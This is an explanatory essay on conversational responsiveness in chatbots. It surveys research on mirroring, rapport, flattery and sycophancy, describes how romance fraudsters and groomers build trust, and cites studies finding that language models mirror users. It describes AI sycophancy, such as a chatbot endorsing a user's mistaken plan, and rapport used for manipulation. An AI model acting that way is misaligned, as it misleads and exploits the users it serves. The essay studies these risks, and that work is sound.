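# Conversational responsiveness in AI: rapport, persuasion and manipulation

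## What is conversational responsiveness, and why might it have two uses?

Conversational responsiveness is the tendency to attend to a conversation partner and adjust to what they say, how they say it and how they seem to feel. People vary in how responsive they are, and so do chatbots built on large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce replies). A highly responsive chatbot is pleasant to talk to and more useful for many purposes. But salespeople and fraudsters cultivate the same habits, so a responsive chatbot may also be better at influencing or exploiting its users.

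Suppose a recently widowed man tells a chatbot that he keeps putting off his wife's pension papers and feels sick whenever another envelope arrives. The chatbot answers, "Feeling sick whenever an envelope arrives is a hard way to live, and I can see why you keep putting it off. It sounds as though you're afraid the money won't stretch. Which letter worries you most?" The reply repeats two of his phrases, names a worry he only hinted at and asks a question that follows from what he wrote.

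A good adviser might write exactly this. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality counsellor around a language model and gave it much the same instructions: briefly reflect the person's answer, recognise the emotion or value underneath, ask one relevant follow-up question, and prefer the person's own details to stock phrases. With a good adviser, the widower's next few messages would deal with deadlines, missing forms and the number of a pensions helpline.

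A fraudster might write the same reply. In romance baiting, weeks of friendly or romantic conversation precede a request for money. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked inside the Southeast Asian compounds that run this fraud, most of them survivors of trafficking. Operators there send frequent personal messages that mirror the target's interests and values, and one trafficked worker described extensive training in how to provide "emotional value". The widower's answer about which letter worries him most would give such an operator a first estimate of his savings. Gressel and colleagues call empathetic, supportive conversation "benign in isolation". The widower couldn't tell from the reply alone whether an adviser or a fraudster wrote it, because the two differ in their aims and in the messages they send later.

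### The parts of responsiveness

Mirroring means repeating or imitating a partner's words, style or mood, as when the chatbot repeats the widower's phrase "putting off". Accommodation means adjusting one's way of speaking towards a partner's, whether or not one agrees with them. A tax official who drops the jargon for a plain-spoken caller is accommodating the caller, even while refusing a refund. Sustained attention means keeping track of what a partner has said and coming back to it, ten minutes or ten days later. Many chatbots now have memory features for this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes these features as distilling a user's past conversations into salient details.

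Psychologists who study close relationships use a related term, perceived partner responsiveness, for the recipient's perception of a partner. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on attachment, explains it as the feeling that a partner understands, validates and cares about the most important aspects of oneself. This feeling can differ from how responsive the partner's behaviour is. A user may feel unheard by a chatbot that tracks every detail, or thoroughly understood after a vague sympathetic phrase.

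### Rapport, warmth and sycophancy

Rapport is a shared sense of ease, attention and goodwill between two conversation partners. An influential model by the psychologists Linda Tickle-Degnen and Robert Rosenthal breaks it into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. Because rapport exists only between two people, it cannot be a personality trait, as *A sequential explanatory mixed-methods study of UK higher education teacher experiences* points out. Responsiveness belongs to one speaker and may or may not produce rapport. The teacher study applied Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's model to university teachers meeting international students online, and *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* applied the same model to police officers telephoning their informants.

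Whether a program can take part in a mutual relationship is doubtful, so researchers who study chatbots mostly rely on the user's sense of rapport. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) hold that AI systems have no emotions and form no bonds. They conclude that behaviour that seeks rapport always carries some risk of deceiving the user about the nature of the system.

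Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Social psychology often uses the word more broadly, for a person's perceived intent towards others as opposed to their competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) lists trustworthiness among the traits that go with warmth, beside friendliness, kindness and sincerity. But if warmth includes seeming trustworthy, warm speakers win trust by definition. Defining warmth as tone alone lets experiments test whether it wins trust. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) comes close to this narrow sense in its training material, for which chatbot answers were rewritten in a warmer style with the content kept the same.

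Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. The popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, covers only responses that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition fits when a user insists on a wrong date, but it fits less well when the widower asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister, because the answer can't be looked up.

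To cover such cases, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet:

1. The user gives a cue, meaning a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, stated or implied.
2. The reply shifts towards that cue, for instance by endorsing it, praising without grounds or leaving an error uncorrected.
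3. The shift costs something in what they call epistemic integrity, such as factual grounding, scrutiny of a premise or a needed caveat.

Suppose the widower says the letters can all wait until spring, but one has a February deadline. The reply "You've earned a rest, spring is fine" meets all three conditions. "No wonder you want to leave them until spring; could we open just the one with the deadline?" acknowledges his feeling without agreeing that every letter can wait. Li and colleagues state that a friendly tone or an adapted style is not by itself a shift towards the user's cue, so on their account a model could consistently mirror a user's manner without being sycophantic.

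Jain and colleagues instead treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring, which either flatters the user's self-image (agreement sycophancy) or slants information towards the user's outlook (perspective sycophancy). They grant that "excessive" calls for a value judgement. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also grades validation by degree and criticises only too much of it. If sycophancy and good listening differ in kind, an engineer can hope to remove one without affecting the other. But if they lie on a single scale, making a system more responsive also moves it towards sycophancy, and the engineer has to decide where to stop.

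Specialists have not agreed on when responsiveness becomes sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while subtler behaviours directed at the user as a person, including mirroring the user's communication style, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Ratings varied considerably between researchers.

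A reply can be warm without being sycophantic, or sycophantic without being warm. Suppose a user plans to put the family savings into a café. A chatbot could disagree warmly: "I can tell how much of yourself is in this, and I'd hate for it to cost you the house. The rent alone is more than the takings you predict." If the plan is poor, this cold reply would be flattery: "Plan reviewed. Quality exceeds professional standard. No changes required." *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) relied on this independence. It used three chatbots with identical instructions on tone, one written to agree with users, one to stay neutral and one to challenge them.

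### Influence and its results

Persuasion is communication that changes what someone believes or does. El-Sayed and colleagues divide it into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Manipulation often has a hidden aim, though philosophers dispute whether the aim has to be hidden.

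The same paper separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs people by subverting their deliberation, even when the outcome is good. Honest argument can also end badly. In the paper's example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They measure how often a model uses manipulative cues and, separately, whether the people talking to it change their beliefs or behaviour. A model that often tries to manipulate people but rarely succeeds would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

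Three further terms describe how a conversation may affect the user. Reliance is following a model's advice in a decision, as when the widower moves his savings because the chatbot recommended it. Compliance is doing what a conversation partner asks, such as typing in an account number on request. Attachment is a felt bond with the model, which researchers may measure by, for example, how sad the user is when the conversations end. None of these guarantees the others. People can follow a satnav's wrong directions without feeling any affection for it, or grow fond of a chatbot whose advice on money they would never take.

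### Dual use, and the worry in steps

Export controllers use "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military applications, and the term has since spread to anything that serves both good and bad ends. It often refers to a tool or a piece of knowledge. Governments can license the sale of a centrifuge and inspect the building that houses it. A journal can decline to print the recipe for a pathogen, though nobody can recall it once it is out. Responsiveness is instead a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way whenever the occasion arises. A model carries it into every conversation, so there is no separate handover at which someone could ask what the user wants it for.

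A disposition can cause harm that nobody intends. A human flatterer wants a promotion or a sale, but Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, attribute sycophancy in models to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement, rather than to any intent. But a disposition can also be conditional. A kind person comforts strangers but refuses to comfort one on a swindler's behalf. Nobody can build that refusal into a tool like a hammer, and whether anyone can build it into a model is an open question.

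Several writers have noticed that responsiveness can be used both to help people and to manipulate them. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) observes that mirroring a person's speech rhythm, gestures and intonation could help an AI assistant or tutor build rapport, but calls for heavy regulation because others could abuse the same technique. El-Sayed and colleagues argue more generally that trust and rapport are a basis for both rational persuasion and manipulation.

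1. Responsiveness creates trust.
2. Trust lowers scrutiny.
3. Lowered scrutiny helps whoever wants something from the person.
4. So a more responsive model gives more help to whoever wants something, whether their purpose is honest or not.

Romance fraud follows this sequence closely. The FBI's *Common Scams and Crimes* page describes how a criminal uses a false identity to gain a victim's affection and trust, then uses the illusion of a close relationship to manipulate or steal from the victim. Such cases show that the sequence sometimes occurs, but not that responsiveness causes it or that a chatbot can start it.

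Whether responsiveness creates trust is an empirical question. Users may like a responsive chatbot without trusting it on anything important, or they may notice the imitation and become warier.

Trust is linked to lower scrutiny partly by definition. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as "willingness to depend" on another party despite the possibility of bad consequences, and people who depend on someone presumably check less. How much less is again an empirical question. The effect may vary with the stakes, and a user at ease may even argue back more freely than a nervous one.

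Lowered scrutiny helps whoever is making a request, almost by definition, but only when scrutiny would have stopped that request. An honest adviser can benefit in this way too, so the help does not by itself imply harm. Concluding that there is harm requires a further premise, either that someone with a bad purpose directs the model or that the model's own training pushes it towards results the user would not want. How often this premise holds is an empirical question, but whether the resulting influence is wrong is an ethical judgement that experiments cannot settle.

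### Three meanings of "separable"

People who ask whether the good use can be had without the bad may have any of three things in mind.

"Separable" may mean separable inside the model, so that developers could train one trait without also strengthening the other. Training would succeed if the model sounded warmer than before but was no more likely to affirm a false belief. Researchers can test this without recruiting users, by comparing a model's answers before and after training.

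They may mean separable in the effects on users. The hope would then be that people enjoy a responsive chatbot more than a curt one but follow its bad advice no more often. Only studies of people can settle whether this happens. Those studies also have to distinguish between good and bad advice, since a chatbot that made people more willing to accept sound medical guidance, but no more willing to accept nonsense, would be a success.

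Or they may mean separable by purpose and circumstances, so that a rule permits a behaviour in one place and bars it in another. A bereavement service might let its chatbot name a user's fears and ask about them the next day, while a regulator forbids an investment platform's chatbot to do the same. Such a rule depends on who runs the conversation, what they stand to gain and what they ask of the user at the end, rather than on the behaviour itself. Its weakness is that fraudsters ignore it, and their early messages look like anyone else's.

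An answer in one sense does not carry over to the others. If developers trained a model to be both warm and scrupulously truthful, a fraudster could still use it to befriend a victim for three weeks and then write the one false message himself. And even if warmth made every model sycophantic, a legislature could still bar warm models from dealing with people's pensions.

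## Do the habits that build rapport between people also help deceive them?

Psychologists were studying rapport among students, shoppers, patients and police suspects long before chatbots could converse. Some of their studies test whether responsiveness wins trust, but far fewer test whether that trust makes people easier to deceive. Two theories dominate the field, one about what the recipient feels and the other about how the speaker adjusts.

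### Feeling understood

Perceived partner responsiveness, the feeling of being understood, validated and cared for, grew out of a 1980s model of intimacy. Earlier models had largely equated intimacy with self-disclosure. The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver thought the listener's response mattered too, because a supportive reply lets closeness grow and a bored or disparaging one stops it. In *The ripening of relationship science*, Reis (2007) proposed the concept as an organising principle for the whole study of relationships. On this account, knowing that a partner admires one's passion for sushi matters less than knowing that the partner respects how one raises one's children.

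Reis reports that believing that support is available predicts well-being better than objective records of support do. In a study of married couples, a person's regard for their spouse added to the spouse's happiness only to the extent that the spouse felt it.

This leaves an opening for a deceiver, who has to produce the feeling but not the care behind it. Reis lists exploitation among the ways self-disclosure can backfire. But the same article cites evidence that perceptions of support partly track real support, and that most people are "tolerably" accurate about how others feel about them. Insecure people even err the other way and dismiss real warmth. A fraudster therefore has to fool people who judge others' feelings fairly well in everyday life, though that accuracy presumably wasn't tested against practised liars.

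### Adjusting how one speaks

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the early 1970s, describes how speakers move towards a partner's way of talking (convergence) or away from it (divergence). Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, name two main motives for convergence: winning approval and making communication easier. Divergence asserts a separate identity.

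People tend to adapt their speech towards that of those who have something to give them. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, cite research from Taiwan in which salespeople switched to their customers' language more than customers switched to theirs. Convergence can also benefit the speaker. The same chapter describes an experiment in which a man addressed slow and fast talkers either at their own speed or at a different one. Those whose speed he matched found him closer and more intimate, and were more likely to agree when he asked for volunteers.

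Listeners have a sense of how much accommodation is appropriate, and they react badly when a speaker exceeds it. Giles and colleagues report that some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents regardless of the residents' abilities. Those who could look after themselves found it demeaning, while some of the frailest found it comforting. *Interlocutors' Age Impacts Teenagers' Online Writing Style* notes that people rarely want full convergence and may take excessive convergence for parody. Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*, classes sycophancy in chatbots as this kind of failed convergence.

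How listeners respond to a speaker who adjusts to them depends largely on the motive they infer. According to Giles and Ogay, they consider how capable the speaker is of adjusting, how much effort the adjustment took and what outside pressure the speaker was under. They can also misread the motive. A speaker may even match someone's language to keep them at a distance. When Castilian speakers tried out their Catalan, Catalans used to answer in Castilian, which matched the visitors' native language but shut them out. So accommodation theory gives no reason to think that friendly adjustment reveals friendly aims, though it does predict that a deceiver who adjusts too eagerly will put people off.

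### Experiments on copying

Chartrand and Bargh published the best-known experiments on mimicry in 1999. In the first, participants unknowingly copied a stranger who rubbed her face or shook her foot. In the second, students spent 15 minutes taking turns describing photographs with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. She copied the posture and mannerisms of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with another 35. On nine-point scales, the mimicked students rated her likability at 6.62 on average, against 5.91 in the other group, and the smoothness of the conversation at 6.76, against 6.02. She kept a neutral face and avoided eye contact with everyone, so smiling should not explain the difference, but she knew whom she was copying and may have treated them differently in other ways.

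An older experiment by James Dabbs, which Chartrand and Bargh discuss, bears more directly on persuasion. Interviewers whose gestures the interviewee copied liked him no more than other interviewers did, but they thought he was better informed and had sounder ideas.

Mimicry can also earn money. For *Mimicry for money* (2003), Rick van Baaren and colleagues had a waitress repeat orders word for word to half her customers but not to the rest. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* reported that copying almost doubled the tips. In a second experiment, copying also raised tips above a baseline, the average tip before the study began. Without that baseline, the difference between the two groups could have meant that customers were punishing a waitress who seemed not to listen.

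The generosity may also extend to third parties. In *Mimicry and Propagation of Prosocial Behavior in a Natural Setting*, researchers' accomplices asked 210 passers-by for directions and mimicked some of them. Further down the street, a different accomplice asked for money, and the mimicked people gave more often and in larger sums. If that result is reliable, one person could benefit from goodwill that another person built.

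Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital chameleons*, replaced the human mimic with a computer-controlled figure in virtual reality. The figure delivered an argument about campus safety while either copying the listener's head movements with a four-second delay or replaying another participant's movements. Listeners found the figure more persuasive and liked it more when it copied them. Eight of the 69 participants noticed the copying, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis.

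### Which results have held up

Later attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, Hale and Hamilton (2016) used avatars because they suspected that human accomplices couldn't copy someone without also changing their own smiles or eye contact. Among 50 participants, avatars that copied head and torso movements earned slightly higher ratings for rapport but not for trust. They then ran a second study, registering its design and analysis in advance. Its 40 participants gave it a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one. In this study, copying made no reliable difference to liking, rapport or trust, or to how often people followed an avatar's advice in a virtual maze.

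Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, counted seven published papers on mimicry by virtual humans, of which three had positive results, two had mixed results and two had null results. They suggest that virtual humans may still be too crude, or that some of the successes with live accomplices may be false positives. They also conclude that people dislike a mimic when they notice the copying. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people noticed copying with a one-second delay, but only one of 26 noticed it with a three-second delay.

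Copying words, the form of mirroring closest to a typed conversation, has done no better in experiments. In *Does it pay to imitate?*, Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021) told 155 participants that they were naming pictures with someone else online, but the partner was a program. For some participants it reused their word, such as "eraser", and for others it always chose the alternative, "rubber". The two groups gave the partner average ratings of 5.60 and 5.57 on a nine-point scale, and contributed 25.9 and 25.5 credits out of 40 in an investment game. A second experiment, in which the partners first introduced themselves, also found no effect. Both experiments compared copying a participant's words with deliberately avoiding them, which should have made any benefit easier to see.

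Lelonkiewicz and colleagues also question the restaurant experiments, because nobody reported checking that the waitress behaved identically apart from the repetition. She may have said less to the other customers and seemed rude. However, *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* describes a later restaurant study in which mimicry again raised tips, and an editorial titled *Interpersonal skills* reports two field experiments, with 46 and 120 people, in which customers were more satisfied with staff who repeated their words. A waitress who repeats an order also shows that she has it right, a reassurance that picture-naming doesn't offer.

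Across these studies, the effect of mimicry on liking shrinks as researchers control everything except the copying. In *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*, Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have rarely checked whether the choice of control condition affects the results. In a separate review, Hale and Hamilton concluded that the link from mimicry to liking "may be fragile".

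Mimicry may build rapport because it responds reliably to the other person, rather than because it copies them. Wicher and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants lifted a hand or foot and watched a hand move on a screen. When the movement on the screen reliably followed their own, participants felt closer to other people and were more willing to help the researcher, whether or not the movements matched. On that evidence, a listener who answers promptly and to the point may earn the same goodwill without imitation.

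Shared tastes can also build trust. In a brain-imaging study covered by the same review, participants learned the artistic preferences of two strangers, one who agreed with them 75% of the time and one who disagreed 75% of the time. They rated the first as more likeable and trustworthy. Other studies suggest that rare shared tastes matter more than common ones, and that people take shared taste in music as a sign of shared values. A fraudster can easily fake such similarity by asking about a person's tastes and then claiming to share them.

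### Flattery that nobody believes

Flattery does not require false statements. Du and colleagues describe it as praise that magnifies partial truths and plays down faults to please its target. People would presumably discount it when the flatterer clearly wants something.

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta had participants read a department store leaflet that praised their sense of style and invited them to shop there. The store had never met them and obviously wanted their business. Participants rated it lower when they had time to consider this than when they had to answer quickly. But their quick reactions predicted how they later responded to the store better than their considered ones did, so recognising the flattery had changed their stated opinion without removing the favourable impression.

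Du and colleagues cite similar findings from studies of computers, in which people feel better and give higher evaluations after a computer flatters them, even when they recognise that the flattery is insincere. These findings support the general idea but don't replicate the department-store experiment. The distinction between quick and considered attitudes still rests largely on Chan and Sengupta's series, and evidence that flattery makes people like a shop doesn't show that it would make them hand over their savings.

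### Therapists and interrogators

Therapists openly rely on rapport. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people who are ambivalent about changing, such as heavy drinkers. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back and encourages any reasons the client gives for changing. The counsellor also gently steers the client by choosing which remarks to reflect.

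Brad Lundahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 119 studies of motivational interviewing. On average, it did better than weak comparisons, such as waiting lists or written materials, by 0.28 standard deviations, a small effect. Its advantage over other specific treatments was 0.09 and not statistically reliable. These studies were mostly experiments, but they tested the whole method, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from rapport. Studies of rapport itself in psychotherapy are mostly correlational. Christoph Flückiger and colleagues (2018) combined 295 of them and found a correlation of about 0.28 between the strength of patients' bond with their therapist and how well they did, but some patients may like their therapist because they are getting better.

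A trial by Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) comes closer to isolating warmth. It divided 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome into three groups. One group waited, one received sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner, and one received the same sham from a practitioner who was warm, attentive and confident. After three weeks, 28% of the first group, 44% of the second and 62% of the third reported adequate relief. Warmth therefore made an inert treatment work better in the patients' own judgement. It could presumably also make a dishonest seller's worthless remedies seem to work better.

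Police interviewing has borrowed from therapy. Laurence Alison and colleagues (2013) used principles from motivational interviewing to code 418 recorded interviews with 29 terrorism suspects in Britain. Suspects cooperated more when interviewers showed respect, listened and adapted to them, and this cooperation came with more useful information. However, the study did not assign suspects to friendly or hostile interviewers, so the link may partly arise because rapport is easier to build with a suspect who already intends to talk.

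One experiment with witnesses complicates the idea that trust lowers scrutiny. Jonathan Vallano and Nadja Schreiber Compo (2011) showed students a mock crime, gave some of them false information about it and then interviewed them, with or without a rapport-building conversation first. Rapport reduced the share of wrong details in their accounts, including details that the researchers had planted. A relaxed witness may find it easier to say "I don't know". But the interviewer wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the effects of rapport with someone who is.

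Undercover police sometimes build rapport in order to deceive. In the Canadian technique known as "Mr Big", officers befriend a suspect, give him work in a fictitious gang and have its boss ask about his past crimes. Nelson Hart, a poor and isolated man, told the boss that he had drowned his two daughters. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled his confessions to the undercover officers inadmissible and held that courts should presume other "Mr Big" confessions inadmissible too. Friendship was only part of the pressure on Hart, who also stood to lose his income and had reason to fear the gang.

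### Fraudsters and child abusers

The linguist David Maurer learned the methods of confidence tricksters from the tricksters themselves. His book *The Big Con* (1940) describes about ten stages of a con, and gaining the victim's confidence is one of the early ones. In later stages, the swindlers let the victim make a real profit, then work out how much money he can raise and send him home to get it. Maurer's swindlers backed up their charm with false evidence and picked victims who were willing to make money dishonestly.

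Romance fraud relies more on the bond. Monica Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people who had encountered it and developed a model in which an attractive profile leads to weeks of intimate contact, then to a request for money, often a small one at first. Victims said the relationship made the request believable. The trafficked workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described the same method from the operator's side, which makes it hard to dismiss as victims' hindsight. But all of this evidence is retrospective and comes from frauds that at least partly succeeded. Without a comparison group of failed approaches, nobody can calculate how much the weeks of friendliness contributed.

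Researchers cannot ethically defraud participants of their savings, but they can study smaller deceptions. Mariëlle Stel, Eric van Dijk and Einav Olivier (2009) had participants talk to someone who was either lying or telling the truth about a donation to charity. Participants told not to mimic their partner were better at distinguishing lies from truth than those who mimicked or behaved as they liked. In this study, the potential victims of deception mimicked the potential deceivers, as people often do when they are getting on. This was a single laboratory experiment with a trivial lie, but it tested the link between rapport and deception more directly than the studies of liking do.

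Research on child sexual abuse also describes abusers building trust before the harm. Georgia Winters, Elizabeth Jeglic and Leah Kaylor (2020) asked experts to review a model of this process. In the model, an abuser selects a child, gains access and develops trust with the child and often with the family. He then breaks down the child's resistance to sexual contact, and afterwards works to keep the abuse secret. Trust gives the abuser time alone with the child and makes adults less likely to suspect him. This evidence also comes from known cases and expert judgement.

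Most of the trust-building behaviours in stage models of grooming, such as attention, help and small gifts, are also things a good coach or uncle does. This is easy to miss in hindsight. Winters and Jeglic (2016) found that people who knew a man in a story had abused a child overestimated how well they would have predicted it from his earlier conduct. A stage model may therefore describe past abuse accurately but still be poor at identifying an abuser from his friendliness alone.

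### Is empathy morally neutral?

The anthropologists Nils Bubandt and Rane Willerslev argue in *The Dark Side of Empathy* (2015) that empathy is not virtuous in itself. Yukaghir hunters in Siberia imitate the movements of an elk so well that the animal comes towards them, and then they shoot it. In eastern Indonesia, someone forged a letter in which Christian leaders appeared to plan attacks on Muslims, and it helped set off violence against Christians in 1999. The forger had to imagine how other people saw the situation to know what they would believe. Bubandt and Willerslev call this "tactical empathy" and argue that the deception works because the deceiver really does understand the other's point of view.

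Whether this counts as empathy depends partly on how the word is defined. Du and colleagues present empathy as grasping another person's thoughts and also resonating with or validating their feelings, with the aim of understanding and helping. By that standard the hunter has only half of it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall separates empathy from sympathy. He uses empathy to mean sharing or imagining another's state of mind, which a sadist can do as well as a nurse. Sympathy, for him, involves concern for the other person's good.

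Experiments suggest that understanding what people think and understanding what they feel can be separate skills. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2008) asked some negotiators to imagine what the other side was thinking and others to imagine what it was feeling. Those who focused on thoughts found more hidden agreements and secured more for themselves. Focusing on feelings helped less and sometimes left the negotiator worse off. A swindler would want to understand a victim's thoughts but could manage without much understanding of their feelings.

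Defenders of empathy reply that genuine care limits what a responsive person will do with what they learn. An adviser who cares about a widower won't use his fear of poverty to sell him an annuity he doesn't need. In the 2013 edition of their textbook on motivational interviewing, Miller and Rollnick added compassion, meaning a commitment to the client's welfare, to the principles of their method, because a skilled salesman could practise the others out of self-interest. Although the reply is persuasive about people who care, it is less help to those they talk to, who can observe the reflective questions but have to infer the commitment behind them.

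Caring about one person can also lead people to treat others unfairly. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) played participants an interview with Sheri, a fictional child with a terminal illness, then let them move her up a waiting list ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. Of those asked to imagine her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective.

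## Do language models mirror and accommodate their users, and why?

Researchers usually measure mirroring in text by counting function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. People use these words on every topic and rarely think about them, so similar rates of use suggest a similar style rather than a shared subject. Language style matching turns the similarity into a score from 0 to 1. For one class of words, the formula is:

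1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

Here a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to the class. If 8% of a user's words are pronouns and 6% of a model's are, the difference is 2 and the sum is 14, so the score is about 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses the class. Researchers then average the scores for several classes, often nine.

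The score treats both speakers alike, so it can't show which of them adjusted to the other. It is also erratic for short messages. If a model's reply contains one quantifier (a word such as "some" or "many") and the user's message contains none, the score for quantifiers drops to almost 0. If neither message contains one, the score is perfect.

Another measure shows who accommodates whom. It takes a speaker's replies to messages that contain a word class, finds the share that also contain that class, and subtracts the share among all the speaker's replies. If a chatbot uses a negation, such as "not", in 50% of all its replies but in 70% of its replies to messages with a negation, its score is 0.20. A score of 0 would mean that the user's negations made no difference to how often the chatbot used them.

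### How closely models match their users

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested sixteen openly available models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. They took existing dialogues between two people, showed a model at least the first five turns and had it write one speaker's remaining lines. The dialogues came from film scripts, radio interviews and everyday conversations written by learners of English. They then compared each model's line with the original line at the same point and with a random line from another conversation.

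Across 16 models and three collections of dialogues, the model's function words matched the previous speaker's better than random lines did in 44 of the 48 combinations. In 79% of combinations, models reused more of the previous speaker's words than the human writers had, and in 62.5% their lines were closer in length to the previous line. Models matched function words more closely than the human writers had in 10% to 56% of combinations, depending on the class of word.

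Some of this matching was probably an artifact of the formula. One of the largest models used few quantifiers whether or not the previous speaker had used any. Only 27% of the previous lines contained a quantifier, so the model often matched its partner because neither used one.

How much the models converged also depended on their training. Each model came in a pretrained version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to answer requests. The instruction-tuned versions generally converged less and were often closer to the human level, although they repeated names from the previous line more than people did.

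Completing somebody else's script is an odd way to hold a conversation. For Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, the material was real conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, with up to 5,000 in each of eight languages. The study used the directional measure, so it could score users and the chatbot separately. For comparison, it scored people talking to people in everyday dialogues and in an online technical support channel. The English results were:

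| Who is adjusting to whom | Function words (average) | Negations | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | about 0 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support | 0.020 to 0.022 | about 0.01 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

ChatGPT adjusted to its users about twice as much as they adjusted to it, while users adjusted to ChatGPT about as much as people adjust to each other. The imbalance appeared in all eight languages. It did not consistently grow or shrink as conversations went on, so the chatbot seems to match its users from the start rather than adapting gradually.

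The figure for nouns should be interpreted carefully, because a useful answer to a question about a file has to mention the file. But human technical helpers have to do that too, and they scored only 0.103. Length may also help explain the difference, since the ChatGPT conversations contained roughly ten times as much text as the support conversations for the same number of turns, which leaves more room to repeat a user's nouns.

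The ChatGPT logs came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Blevins cites a similar imbalance in a separate study of 1,319 English conversations with the later GPT-4o. These findings don't establish how much the models of late 2026 converge, and developers can change a model's style considerably between versions.

### Whether users like it

If mirroring builds rapport, people should prefer a chatbot that mirrors them more. Brandt and Wang (2025) tested this in *The Adaptation Paradox* with 162 American adults, who each talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half of them, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to adopt a casual and friendly tone. The other half talked to a chatbot with a fixed instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal.

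Participants preferred the chatbot with the fixed style, rating it more satisfying, more personal and more humanlike. They even rated it better at adapting to them, at 4.14 on a five-point scale against 3.74 for the chatbot that followed their style. Ratings of trust and rapport did not differ reliably between the two.

Brandt and Wang suggest that the constant adjustments made the adaptive chatbot seem incoherent, as if it had no settled character. That would fit the finding from accommodation theory that listeners react badly to a speaker who adjusts too much. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

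The experiment is also a weaker test of mirroring than it looks, because average language style matching did not differ between the two chatbots. The adaptive chatbot's score stayed steady over the conversation, while the other's declined. The ChatGPT logs suggest that a model may mirror users without being told to. If so, the experiment compared ordinary mirroring with ordinary mirroring plus a clumsier kind. It doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that didn't mirror them at all.

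A designer could try to keep the mirroring and remove the instability. Brandt replayed the logs of the 162 conversations through a simulation that described each message by eight features of style, including informality, sentiment and sentence length. The simulation compared a policy that let the chatbot copy every shift in the user's style with one that smoothed the shifts over time and capped their size. The capped policy raised the similarity between the chatbot's successive replies from 0.542 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 means an identical style, and reduced its similarity to the user by 17%. It also cut the rate of jarring changes in tone from 0.254 to 0.092. On three public collections of dialogues, the loss of similarity to the user was larger. Nobody rated the simulated replies, so it is unknown whether users would prefer the steadier chatbot.

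People do seem to like a friendly tone, though that is different from mirroring. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 470 people tried to find an embassy on a map. Some had help from a friendly chatbot, some from a terse one, and some clicked through written directions. On a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, the friendly chatbot averaged about 102 and the terse one about 96. The embassy was found by 76% of people with the friendly chatbot and 62% of those with the terse one, but people with written directions did best.

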